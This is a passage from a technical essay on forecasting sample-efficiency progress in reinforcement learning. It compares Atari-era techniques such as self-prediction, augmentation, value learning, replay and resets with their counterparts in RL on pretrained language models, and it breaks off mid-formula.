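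Value learning accounts for more of the progress when agents train for longer. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares agents after 10 million frames, 25 times the Atari 100k limit. DQN had a mean score of 25% and Rainbow 108%. ULD, which learns its features by modelling how the game changes, reached 254%, and DreamerV3 reached 374%. On a logarithmic scale, the step from DQN to Rainbow is just over half of the rise from DQN to DreamerV3, and the step from Rainbow to ULD is about a third. These proportions are only a rough guide, because a few games with very high scores can dominate a mean and ULD differs from Rainbow in more than its features.

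### From ablations to shares

In the BBF ablations, the loss from removing a component isn't its share of the total gain, because the components affect one another. For example, an agent might need 800,000 steps to reach some score, 400,000 with resets added, still 800,000 with only a larger network added, and 100,000 with both. These numbers are invented, but real agents show a similar interaction. SR-SPR gets much worse when its network grows, while BBF, with its other changes, gets better.

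The total gain in the example is three doublings. Removing the resets from the finished agent raises the requirement from 100,000 to 800,000 steps, or three doublings. Removing the larger network instead raises it to 400,000 steps, or two doublings. Together these add up to five doublings, two more than the total gain.

One can instead add the components in sequence, but then the credit depends on the order. If resets are added first, they get credit for one doubling and the network gets credit for two. If the network is added first, resets get credit for all three. Averaging a component's credit over all possible orders gives its Shapley value, which here is two doublings for resets and one for the network. Shapley values always add up to the total, but computing them requires training an agent with every combination of components, or 128 agents for seven components. *Slow and Steady Wins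 the Race* lists 2.8 GPU-hours per run for BBF, so five runs of each agent on all 26 games would take up to about 47,000 GPU-hours.

If one component can do part of another's work, as the network's slow-moving copy might for self-prediction, the performance lost by removing either one understates what the two achieve together. Ablations also usually keep the remaining settings fixed, even though researchers chose those settings for the complete agent, so retuning might recover some of the lost performance.

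Another problem is that the ablations measure lost points at a fixed number of samples, while a forecaster needs to know how many more samples the weaker agent would take to catch up. Without self-prediction, BBF's score falls by 0.114. The weaker agent would need about 1.5 times as many samples to make up the difference if it gained 0.2 with every doubling of its data, but almost five times as many if it gained only 0.05.

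The available scores give only a broad range for how much of the progress on Atari 100k came from self-prediction. Data-Efficient Rainbow scored 0.183, SPR 0.337, SR-SPR 0.631 and BBF 1.045. The step from Data-Efficient Rainbow to SPR, which also added augmentation, accounts for 18% of the total rise in points and 35% of the rise on a logarithmic scale. Removing the self-prediction loss from the finished BBF at two updates per step gives an estimate of 15% in points and 8% on a logarithmic scale. A reasonable range is therefore 8% to 35% of the rise in score. Self-prediction's share of the samples saved could fall outside that range.

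### What a share does to a forecast

If the share were known, working out its effect on a forecast would be simple. Let G be the factor by which efficiency improved, which amounts to log₂ G doublings. If D is the time each doubling took, the whole improvement took D · log₂ G. Now suppose that a fraction s of the doublings came from something that isn't available in the new setting. The number of doublings left is (1 − s) · log₂ G, so

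remaining gain = 2^((1 − s) · log₂ G) = G^(1 − s)

and, if these fewer doublings are spread over the same period,

new doubling time = D / (1 − s)

The fraction applies to the number of doublings in G. A sixteenfold gain is four doublings, so losing half of them leaves two, or a fourfold gain. Halving 16 directly would give eightfold, twice the correct figure. The table uses BBF's sixteenfold gain and the 11-month doubling time that Dorner found for reaching DQN's level on Atari.

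| Unavailable share s | What is left of a 16-fold gain | Doubling time | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16-fold | 11 months | 9.7-fold |
| 0.25 | 8-fold | 14.7 months | 5.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold | 22 months | 3.1-fold |
| 0.75 | 2-fold | 44 months | 1.8-fold |

The doubling time rises faster at higher values of s. Going from 0 to 0.25 adds less than four months, but going from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 22. An error of ten percentage points in s therefore matters much more when s is high than when it is low.

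The formula also assumes that the other techniques would have arrived at the same pace if researchers had not needed to work on representations. But some of those researchers would have worked on other problems instead, and progress there might have been faster. In that case, the longer doubling times in the table are too pessimistic.

The right value of s, the share of progress due to better representations, depends on which results were used to estimate the doubling time D. The 11-month figure comes from agents that did almost no explicit representation learning, so there is little to subtract. For robots learning from images, D is about 5 months and s is perhaps 0.55. Removing that share gives the 11 months seen with simulator state, which is the same calculation in reverse. On Atari 100k, the nine doublings from DQN in early 2015 to BBF in mid-2023 also took about 11 months each. Even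 if self-prediction and augmentation accounted for the same 8% to 35% of progress over that whole period, removing them would lengthen the doubling time only to between 12 and 17 months.

A forecast of much slower progress needs another reason, such as evidence that language models can't use the other techniques either. The formula still applies, because s can include any gain that doesn't carry over. If representation learning accounts for 35% of the doublings and better value learning for another 40%, and neither carries over, s is 0.75 and efficiency doubles every 44 months.

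## Whether pretraining does the same work

Self-supervised losses and data augmentation helped game agents learn what the screen shows (perception), how the game changes (dynamics) and which differences to ignore (invariance), all of which they learn slowly from the score alone. If a language model has already learned all three in pretraining, these techniques should add little.

Pretraining and an extra loss can both help in different ways, so showing that pretraining helps doesn't show that it provides the same benefit as the loss. A better experiment is to train agents with and without pretraining, and to train each kind with and without the extra loss. If the loss helps much less after pretraining, the benefits overlap.

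### Atari agents pretrained on recorded play

Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment on Atari 100k. For each game, they pretrained a vision network on recorded play without the rewards. Their method, SGI, trains the network to predict its own future features (SPR's loss), to work out which action led from one screen to the next, and to choose actions that lead to a given screen. The agent then played the usual 100,000 steps with rewards. These are the median human-normalised scores:

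| Start | Reward only | Reward and self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 16.1% | 34.3% |
| Pretrained weights | 45.2% | 67.9% |

Self-prediction multiplied the median score by 2.1 from a random start and by 1.5 after pretraining, so pretraining replaced a little under half of self-prediction's benefit on a logarithmic scale. The overlap looks much larger in the mean score, which self-prediction raised from 31.5% to 56.5% without pretraining but only from 111.4% to 114.9% with it. However, a few very high scores may hide the effect in the mean, since dropping self-prediction after pretraining lowered the score in 19 of the 26 games.

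Any remaining benefit is surprising, because the network had already trained on the same loss in the same game. Stability may be part of the explanation. In BBF, self-prediction seemed to help partly by keeping the network from changing too quickly, which pretraining can't do in advance. RL did damage the pretrained features. When Schwarzer and colleagues let all the weights change at the normal rate, the median was 42.9%. Freezing the vision network gave 49.9%, and the 67.9% in the table required learning rates 100 times lower for the pretrained parts.

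The quality of the recordings and the size of the network also mattered. The pretrained agents in the table learned from recordings of DQN agents at various stages of training, with 3 million steps per game, or about two days of play. With twice as many steps and a larger network, the median rose to 75.3%. Pretraining on recordings of random play gave a median of 32.6%, no better than no pretraining. With the small vision network from the original DQN, even pretraining on the DQN agents' recordings raised the median only to 42.3%, about what SPR had reached without pretraining.

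SGI reduces the amount of rewarded play the agent needs, but not the total amount of play, because its recordings contain at least 30 times as many steps as the agent then takes. The recordings also came from the same game the agent had to learn, which makes this a favourable case for pretraining.

### Vision models trained on photographs and video

General-purpose vision models are a closer parallel to language models, because developers train both on broad data with no particular task in mind. Several research groups had reported that such vision models help robots learn from images. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, suspected that these groups had compared the models with weak baselines. They trained a small vision network from scratch, using the random image shifts from DrQ, and compared it with three pretrained models on 17 tasks, some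 learned through RL and others by imitating recorded demonstrations.

The network trained from scratch did about as well as the frozen pretrained models in most settings. In a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, for example, it succeeded 22% of the time without shifts and 75% with them, compared with 81% for the best pretrained model. The pretrained models had a slight advantage with 10 demonstrations but generally lost it with 100. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result. Its agents, which plan with a learned model, learned no faster with pretrained vision than from scratch.

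Hansen and colleagues also let the pretrained models keep learning, with and without shifted images. They did this only for imitation, on tasks with the simulated hand:

| Starting network | Frozen | Trained further, no shifts | Trained further, with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 19.4% | 63.1% |
| PVR, trained on photographs | 52.9% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| MVP, trained on images of people handling objects | 44.0% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
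| R3M, trained on first-person video | 64.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |

Shifts added 44 percentage points when starting from random weights and between 12 and 25 points when starting from pretrained ones, so pretraining had supplied some of the invariance but not all of it. Shifts also reduced the benefit of pretraining. R3M's lead over random weights fell from 36 points to 17, and PVR's fell from 31 to 2.

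Hansen and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to a mismatch between the pretraining data, which show the real world, and the tests, most of which use simulated images. Even a broad prior can fit a particular task poorly. The researchers also suspect that the tasks were too visually simple for a richer representation to help.

### Wikipedia and simulated robots

*Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) tested whether training on text could help a robot. It used the Decision Transformer, a network that learns from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. The network reads a sequence of states, actions and desired future rewards, and predicts the next action. When it had first trained on Wikipedia, or started as the language model GPT-2, it scored higher and trained 3 to 6 times faster than it did from scratch.

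The speed-up is in training time on a fixed set of recordings, so it isn't a gain in sample efficiency. Later work also cast doubt on the role of language. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the comparison on 12 sets of robot recordings, with 20 runs each. The average score was 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 after pretraining on Wikipedia, and 73.6 after pretraining to predict meaningless sequences. These sequences were built from a set of 100 symbols, and each symbol depended only on the one before, with randomly chosen probabilities. Pretraining on them also took only a quarter as many updates as pretraining on Wikipedia. Even symbols drawn independently at random worked at least as well as Wikipedia.

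In a second attempt to reproduce the result, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the Wikipedia method did worse than no pretraining on two sets of recordings from a simulated kitchen. It scored 20.4 and 21.7, compared with 33.8 and 52.8 without pretraining. Their own method, LaMo, scored 46.6 and 64.2. LaMo starts from GPT-2, trains only 0.7% of the weights and continues training on text prediction. Its advantage was largest when data were scarce. With 1% of one set of kitchen recordings, LaMo scored 11.6, the Wikipedia method 9.2 and the plain Decision Transformer 0.9.

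Shi and colleagues also report that better language pretraining gave better results, which is hard to reconcile with the success of random symbols. They ran each experiment only three times, so the disagreement may be partly noise. Wikipedia contains almost nothing about the joint angles of a simulated robot, so these networks probably gained a good starting point for processing sequences rather than knowledge of the task. Language models have much more relevant knowledge when the game is in words.

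### Language models that suggest moves

In text games, a language model can help an RL agent that otherwise starts from scratch. Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, gave the agent's situation to a fixed model with 7 billion weights and collected five suggested actions. A small network then estimated the value Q of each suggestion, and the agent favoured those with higher values. With enough suggestions, the probability of choosing action a in situation s approaches

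q(a | s) ∝ p_LLM(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Here p_LLM is the probability that the language model suggests the action, and α controls how strongly the learned values override the suggestions. Only the small value network is trained on rewards.

One of the test environments was ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with up to 50 possible actions at each step and a reward only at the end. Suppose a task needs ten steps, with one right action out of 50 at each. An agent that acts at random has a 1 in 50¹⁰ chance of finishing it. If the right action is always among the five suggestions and the agent picks randomly from those, the chance rises to 1 in 5¹⁰, which is ten billion times better. Real tasks are easier, but the example shows why suggestions matter so much when rewards are rare. In Yan and colleagues' experiments on learning from recorded play, the agent needed over 90% fewer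 samples with the suggestions than without them.

A language model's suggestions can help an RL agent even if they are mediocre. Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, had a language model play ten episodes of simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They trained a small RL agent on those episodes, then let it learn on its own. The agent needed between a tenth and half as much data as one trained from scratch. Episodes from a random policy didn't help in the same way. Results didn't clearly differ between language models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, but one with 0.5 billion was useless.

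In both experiments, the language model gave the agent knowledge of what to try, which is different from perception, dynamics or invariance. People in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues had the same kind of advantage when they knew that a key opens a door. Self-supervised losses never gave Atari agents such knowledge, so the gains from the language model can't show that pretraining replaces those losses.

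Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, argue that a language model's knowledge of what is plausible doesn't tell it how a particular environment behaves, a problem they call the prior-dynamics mismatch. In the text adventure Detective, they compared several ways of using a language model with 3 billion weights. Scores stayed low when the model chose the actions itself, when RL trained it directly, and when it served as the model of the game's dynamics. A separate agent that used it only to encode the text did better, but stopped improving at a lower score than their own method, PriorZero.

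PriorZero leaves the dynamics to a separate network that learns from play and searches ahead, as MuZero does. The language model influences only the first move of each search:

P(a) = (1 − α) · π_WM(a) + α · π_LLM(a)

π_WM is the learned game model's preference for each action, π_LLM is the language model's preference, and α is 0.5. Later moves in the search start from imagined states, which have no text for the language model to read. During training, the game model's value estimates also supply the signal that improves the language model.

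PriorZero reached high scores much earlier than the same search agent without a language model in two of four text adventures. In Detective, the agent without the language model learned faster at first, but PriorZero overtook it. In Zork, a long dungeon game, PriorZero ended with a higher score. The language model's prior thus helped most with exploration, and the agent still had to learn the dynamics from play. But Xiong and colleagues used a small model and ran each failed alternative only once, so their results are weak evidence of how well the best models of 2026 can predict dynamics.

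### Language models that play for themselves

*GlyphBench*, by Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), tests stronger models directly on games. It presents each game as a grid of text symbols with a legend, so a language model can read where things are. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the survival game Craftax in three formats. The model scored 11.4% of the maximum reward with the grid, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions. These are averages over only five episodes, but the grid was also best for the two other models tested.

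The rules and the underlying game were the same each time, so the difference comes from how well the model could use its input. Pretraining had evidently not taught it to represent every format equally well. But a researcher can improve a language model's perception without extra samples by rewriting the input, whereas an Atari agent needs many frames of training to learn to read its screen.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues then used RL to train a model with 4 billion weights on 100 of their games at once. Returns in these games run from −1 to 1. The model's average return on new instances rose from 0.012 to 0.319 in 100 updates, which used 102,400 rollouts, or about 1,000 per game. The model clearly lacked the skills it needed before this training. The training also helped outside the games, raising the model's accuracy on a separate set of reasoning problems from 56.0% to 63.5%. RL on mathematics,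 with the same recipe, raised that accuracy to 62.3%.

A stronger base model can also have much of this skill before RL starts. Across 303 games, a 27-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for games scored 0.436 higher on average than the 4-billion-parameter model did before RL. This gap is larger than the smaller model's gain from RL, although the two figures cover different sets of games.

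The strongest models have improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3, a test that places them in small, unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

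These scores weaken any claim that language models can't learn how a new environment behaves. But ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within an episode, where the weights stay fixed and the model must work out the game from the text of its attempt so far. A high score therefore doesn't show how many rollouts RL would need to build a lasting skill, or whether an auxiliary loss would reduce that number.

### Predicting what the environment will do

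The most direct test is to add an auxiliary loss to RL on a language model. Even before any such training, language models can predict the results of actions to some extent. In *R-WoM* (2025), models had to pick the true next state of a computer screen from two similar candidates. Most were right over 75% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but leaves room for improvement.

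Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained models to work in a computer terminal. The model types a command, the terminal prints a result, and a program checks at the end whether the task is done. GRPO trains only on the tokens that the model wrote, so when all 16 attempts at a task fail, the pages of error messages that the terminal printed go to waste. ECHO also trains the model to predict those printed tokens:

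L = L_GRPO + λ · L_prediction

The prediction loss is ordinary next-token loss, and λ is 0.05. The method needs no extra rollouts and very little extra computation, because the model already processes the terminal's output to generate its next command. At a λ of 0.1, results stalled or got worse. At 0.2, some models ended up issuing useless commands whose output was easy to predict, a collapse similar to the one that must be prevented in SPR.

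Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, tested a similar loss, PaW, on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The first two rows of the table show their results for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The other rows show results from ECHO for models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights. Each cell gives the success rate for GRPO alone, then for GRPO with prediction.

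| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 70.0% → 77.9% | 77.6% → 80.6% |
| WebShop | 60.6% → 68.6% | 66.5% → 70.5% |
| Terminal tasks like those in training | 54.9% → 63.7% | 60.3% → 65.0% |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite, harder terminal tasks | 9.5% → 11.4% | 9.8% → 15.1% |
| TerminalBench-2.0, harder still | 2.7% → 5.2% | 5.2% → 10.8% |

Prediction helped in every row, so pretraining had not already provided all of its benefit. But in the first three rows, it removed 20% to 26% of the smaller models' failures and only 12% or 13% of the larger models'. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a stronger RL algorithm on ALFWorld, where prediction removed 23% of failures at 1.5 billion weights and 11% at 7 billion. If the trend continues, the prediction loss would do little for a frontier model on familiar kinds of task.

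The last two rows show the opposite pattern. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room to learn general facts about terminals, while in a smaller one the two objectives compete. But the success counts on TerminalBench-2.0 are small. Each model made 445 attempts, five at each of 89 tasks, and successes rose from 12 to 23 for the smaller model and from 23 to 48 for the larger one.

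The gain in sample efficiency is about one doubling at best. The 8-billion-parameter model reached GRPO's best overall score in 240 updates instead of 460. The 14-billion-parameter model needed 380 updates either way, though it went on to a higher score.

ECHO seems to teach dynamics. The researchers tested the models on terminal sessions from a different, stronger model. GRPO alone barely changed how well they predicted the terminal output. With ECHO, the typical probability that the 8-billion-parameter model assigned to the correct token rose from about 75% to 93% on tasks like those in training, and from about 63% to 73% on a less familiar set. In some cases the model improved even without the reward, just by acting and predicting the results. Its success rate rose by up to 10 points on one set of Python tasks but fell by 4 points on TBLite.

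A more specialised prior can provide some of the auxiliary loss's benefit. Shrivastava and colleagues also ran RL on a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on about 15,000 expert terminal sessions. Adding prediction to its RL raised the number of successes on TerminalBench-2.0 only from 34 to 35, but on tasks like those in training it still raised the score from 63.5% to 73.1%. Without any expert sessions, ECHO recovered about half of their benefit on TerminalBench-2.0 and nearly all of it on the easier tests. A lab that puts many such sessions into mid-training should therefore expect less from the auxiliary loss.

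In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), small networks trained from scratch had to keep track of a hidden state. An auxiliary loss that taught them the state directly added almost nothing when RL had already learned it, and more when RL had failed to. These results suggest that an auxiliary loss generally helps with whatever neither pretraining nor reward has taught, and that the amount it helps will differ from task to task.

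### Choosing what to predict

Text from a terminal or a shop page is full of random identifiers and product names that no model could predict and that don't affect the next decision. SPR avoided this kind of problem by predicting features instead of pixels. PaW predicts the raw text, but it replaces the usual loss for each token, −log p, with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Tokens with a probability near zero then have little effect on training. PaW also ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, and it scales down the whole loss as the success rate rises.

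Others choose the targets more selectively. *Model What Matters* (2026) trains only on the parts of an observation that the model's later responses use. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), the model first writes a description of the environment, including what is still uncertain, and the training targets address those points. This consistently worked better than predicting the next observation. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) adds a warm-up stage in which the model learns to predict the results of its own actions before other training begins. Researchers have started to refine auxiliary losses for language models much as they did for game agents between 2019 and 2021, so results from the first versions may understate what the approach can achieve.

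### Wrong predictions and random rewards

Better scores don't prove that a model benefited from learning the dynamics. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested a method that uses GRPO to reward a model for predicting the next observation, with no reward for completing the task. In one version they replaced the true observation with one from an unrelated moment, so the model trained on wrong answers. In another they ignored the prediction and set the reward by a coin flip. These are the results for a model with 7 billion weights on ALFWorld, with a list of allowed actions in the prompt:

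| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Steps without a valid action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 63.3% |
| Match with the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 19.4% |
| Match with an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.3% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

Training on wrong answers kept 89% of the gain in solved tasks, and training on coin flips kept 73%. The last column shows a possible reason: before training, nearly two-thirds of the model's steps were commands that the game couldn't execute, and every kind of training largely eliminated these. The trained models also compared more alternatives before acting and got stuck in loops less often. When the prompt didn't list the allowed actions, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three, solving 9.0% of tasks, compared with 14.5% for wrong answers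 and 14.3% for coin flips.

A coin flip contains no information about the game, so the training must have brought out abilities that the model already had. That supports the view that most of the model's ability comes from the pretrained prior and RL only has to adjust it slightly.

The result doesn't carry over directly to ECHO and PaW, which add prediction to a reward for completing the task. Their baseline has already had RL on that reward and has presumably learned to issue valid commands, so their gains are less likely to be a side effect of training in general. The missing comparison is a run of ECHO in which the model learns to predict output from the wrong commands. If it scored as well as the original, the auxiliary loss would be helping for some reason other than teaching the model dynamics.

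### Rephrased questions

In language-model RL, the closest equivalent to shifting an image is rewording a problem, because the right answer stays the same. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on several rephrasings of each question in a standard mathematics set of about 7,500 problems. On pass@32, the share of test problems a model solves at least once in 32 attempts, these models matched models trained by ordinary methods on up to 2.5 times as many original questions.

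A model that already treated every wording of a problem alike would gain little from rephrasing, so the gain looks like evidence that pretraining had not taught full invariance. But rewording can also make a problem slightly easier or harder, so some versions may produce a mix of right and wrong answers where the original produced only wrong ones, and GRPO can learn from that mix. A gain from invariance should shrink as models get larger and better at reading, while a gain from mixed results could persist on any problem near the limit of what the model can solve. The experiment used models with only 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, too narrow a range to distinguish the two explanations.

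The new versions reduce the number of original questions needed but not the number of rollouts, since the model still has to attempt each version. That helps a lab that is short of good problems, but it doesn't by itself make RL more sample-efficient in the sense that Dorner measured.

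## Whether the other game techniques help a pretrained model

Most of the progress on Atari came from techniques other than self-prediction and altered images: better value estimates, heavier reuse of old experience, resets, larger networks and search. If these also help pretrained models, forecasters can still learn from past progress in games, even though models now learn much of their representations during pretraining.

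In 2025, the other game techniques did not seem to help pretrained models. GRPO, the standard method, has no value function, discards each rollout after a few updates, and never resets the network or searches ahead. In 2026, several groups got better results by restoring value functions and reusing recent rollouts, but the gains were moderate and both techniques needed substantial adaptation. Resetting weights to random values still looks unusable, and published recipes make little use of search.

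### Two uses for a value function

In games, a reward often comes long after the move that led to it. Value estimates carry the credit back to that move, and multi-step targets do so faster. DQN also needs the estimates to choose its moves.

A language model already has a policy, so it can choose tokens without estimating values. But its only reward may come after thousands of tokens, which is an extreme form of the delay problem. A value function, usually called a critic in this field, can supply a baseline, so that failing an easy problem counts for more than failing a hard one. It can also assign credit within an answer by estimating where the chance of success rose or fell.

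GRPO's group average already provides a baseline. But GRPO can't assign credit within an answer, so a correct first step in a failed answer gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that made it fail.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a critic alongside the policy. Let V(s_t) be the critic's estimate of the final reward, given the problem and the first t tokens of the answer. The next token changes that estimate by

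δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where the reward r_t is zero until the last token. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so V is zero. The token's advantage combines this change with the later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later changes get. At 0, a token gets credit only for the immediate change, so any error in the critic directly affects the update. At 1, the sum reduces to the actual reward minus V(s_t), which is right on average but noisy. The following invented example treats each step of a failed answer as a single token. The answer earns 0, and a right one would have earned 1.

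| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct substitution | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Arithmetic slip | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Wrong final answer | 0.1 | – | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training reinforces the good step when λ is 0 but discourages all three steps when λ is 1, although the slip still receives most of the penalty.

### Why GRPO drops the critic

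One reason is that the critic is usually a second copy of the language model with a new output layer, which roughly doubles the memory that training needs. The other reason is that critics often failed on long answers. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes this to a critic that predicts badly before and during training, and to a final reward that never reaches the early tokens. At λ = 0.95, a common setting for shorter tasks, a change 200 tokens later has a weight of less than 0.0001. Newer methods set λ to 1 − 1/(1.5T) for an answer of T tokens, so the outcome has a weight of about 0.51 at the first token, however long the answer is.

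*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that critics start badly partly because they are trained on too few long answers that succeed. In one model with 35 billion weights, only 5% of the initial answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% late in training. A critic trained on the initial answers could easily learn to predict that long answers fail.

The critic's new output layer also causes trouble, since it starts from random weights. It had only 2,048 weights but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient in the first ten updates. Training software usually scales down any update above a certain size, so this layer's large gradients also shrank the updates to the rest of the network. The critic therefore has the Atari agent's problem on a smaller scale, since only part of it has to learn from scratch.

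A more basic limit may be that an ordinary critic reads a partial answer and outputs a number in a single pass, while judging whether a half-finished proof will succeed may take as much reasoning as finishing it. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights to predict one fixed model's success. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between repeated runs. *TPPO* (2026) gives examples in which a PPO critic gets even the direction of a change wrong. *GRPO-λ* (2025) points out that a critic can also lag behind the policy as the policy improves.

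### Critics that beat GRPO

Three of the 2026 projects compared a repaired critic with a form of GRPO. The third, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), also tested programming. SWE-bench Verified, in the table, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

| Work | Model size | Tests | GRPO variant | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
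| Shan and colleagues | 8 billion | Six mathematics benchmarks | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| Hou and colleagues | 30 billion | Four mathematics benchmarks, using Python | 79.6% | 83.6% |
| Hou and colleagues | 30 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 27.0% | 29.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | 35 billion | Seven benchmarks, mostly science and mathematics | 76.4% | 80.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | 397 billion | Five similar benchmarks | 85.1% | 87.3% |

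Shan and colleagues let the critic reason in words before it rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. They also give it the policy's size and recent success rate, because the chance that a partial answer succeeds depends on which policy completes it. Unlike ordinary critics, these reasoning critics became more accurate as they grew. The reasoning critic picked the most promising of eight continuations 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing. With either critic, the policy learned faster than with GRPO at first. The ordinary critic's lead had nearly vanished by the end of training, while the reasoning critic kept its lead but used about 2.1 times the resources of PPO per iteration.

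Hou and colleagues use the critic instead of groups. Their policy writes one answer to each problem, and training can use it as soon as it finishes, whereas GRPO has to wait for the slowest answer in each group. They update the critic twice for every policy update, freeze its attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to one another), and train it beforehand on much more data. These details matter, because a plain version of VAPO, an earlier critic method, collapsed after about 90 steps. When they replaced the critic with a running average of past rewards for each problem, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest fell from 97.3% to 79.8%. The Chinese company Z.ai used the full method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights.

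Some of the gain in this experiment probably comes from fresher data rather than better credit assignment. Ignoring every token whose probability had changed too much since the model generated it also mattered more than the critic. This raised the average on the four mathematics benchmarks to 79.6%, from the 67.7% that standard GRPO reached before it collapsed. The critic and single answers together added the last four points.

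Shen and colleagues also use the critic to choose problems. Before the model writes anything, the critic's estimate for a problem, combined with past results, gives a predicted pass rate p. The program then accepts the problem with probability

a_min + (1 − a_min) · 4p(1 − p)

where a_min is a small minimum. Apart from that minimum, a problem with p = 0.5 is always accepted and one with p = 0.05 only 19% of the time. Fewer rollouts then go to groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. For the 35-billion-parameter model, about 1.5 of the 4.1 points gained came from this selection, which leaves 2.6 for the critic's other effects. The 397-billion-parameter model gained its 2.2 points without it.

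We can't tell from these comparisons how many rollouts a critic saves, because they report scores after a set amount of training or at each run's best point. Shen and colleagues' method also takes 27% to 40% more time per step, and GRPO might close part of the gap with the same extra time. Shen and colleagues did not check how much results vary between training runs. Still, several teams found the advantage, in models with 1.5 billion to 397 billion weights, so value functions probably help pretrained models.

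The specific inventions from Atari carry over less well. Double DQN's correction is irrelevant because these critics never take a maximum. Hou and colleagues and Shen and colleagues train their critics on the final outcome instead of on later estimates, so the problem of propagating value from state to state, which occupied game researchers for years, barely arises. BBF shortens its targets to three steps, whereas critics for long answers work best with targets that span nearly the whole answer. A forecaster can expect gains from value learning in general, but not the same sequence of improvements as in games.

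### Replay and resets

Game agents train on stored experience many times because play is scarce, while language-model RL mostly uses each rollout for a few updates and discards it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that rollouts are relatively easy for a language model to produce, since they need only the model's own computation. Yet generating them can take about 80% of training time, according to Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) in *ReFlow*, so reusing them could save a lot of time. However, the policy changes quickly, so old rollouts soon stop resembling what the model would write. When Tian and colleagues mixed in a fixed share of rollouts from the previous step, a model with 4 billion weights learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. Replay works better with limits on the age of rollouts. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay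 for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) discard old rollouts, keep fresh ones in every batch and favour those with large advantages. Their method beat GRPO at three model sizes. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly lowers the priority of an episode as it ages. Tian and colleagues' full system, which reuses recent rollouts and also manages hardware better, raised training throughput by up to 2.06 times with comparable or better results. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* concludes that training only on fresh data is wasteful whenever generation takes a lot of compute.

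In games, heavy replay makes an agent overfit to its early experience, a problem that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls primacy bias. This happens because the replay buffer fills gradually, so the agent trains on its earliest experience most often. Resets undo this overfitting. Resetting a whole network sharply reduces performance, as *AltNet* (2025) notes, but a game agent can recover because its buffer contains everything it has learned from.

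A language model's stored rollouts don't include the trillions of tokens from pretraining. Resetting even just the last layers would make the model output nearly random tokens, so GRPO would have no correct answers to learn from. Even if it did, rewards carry far too little information to rebuild the lost knowledge.

A milder reset moves the weights back towards the pretrained model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, first showed that language models can suffer from primacy bias. They trained a Llama model 200 times on one small batch, then on the rest of the data as usual, and its mathematics never fully recovered. Their remedy is

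θ ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ_initial

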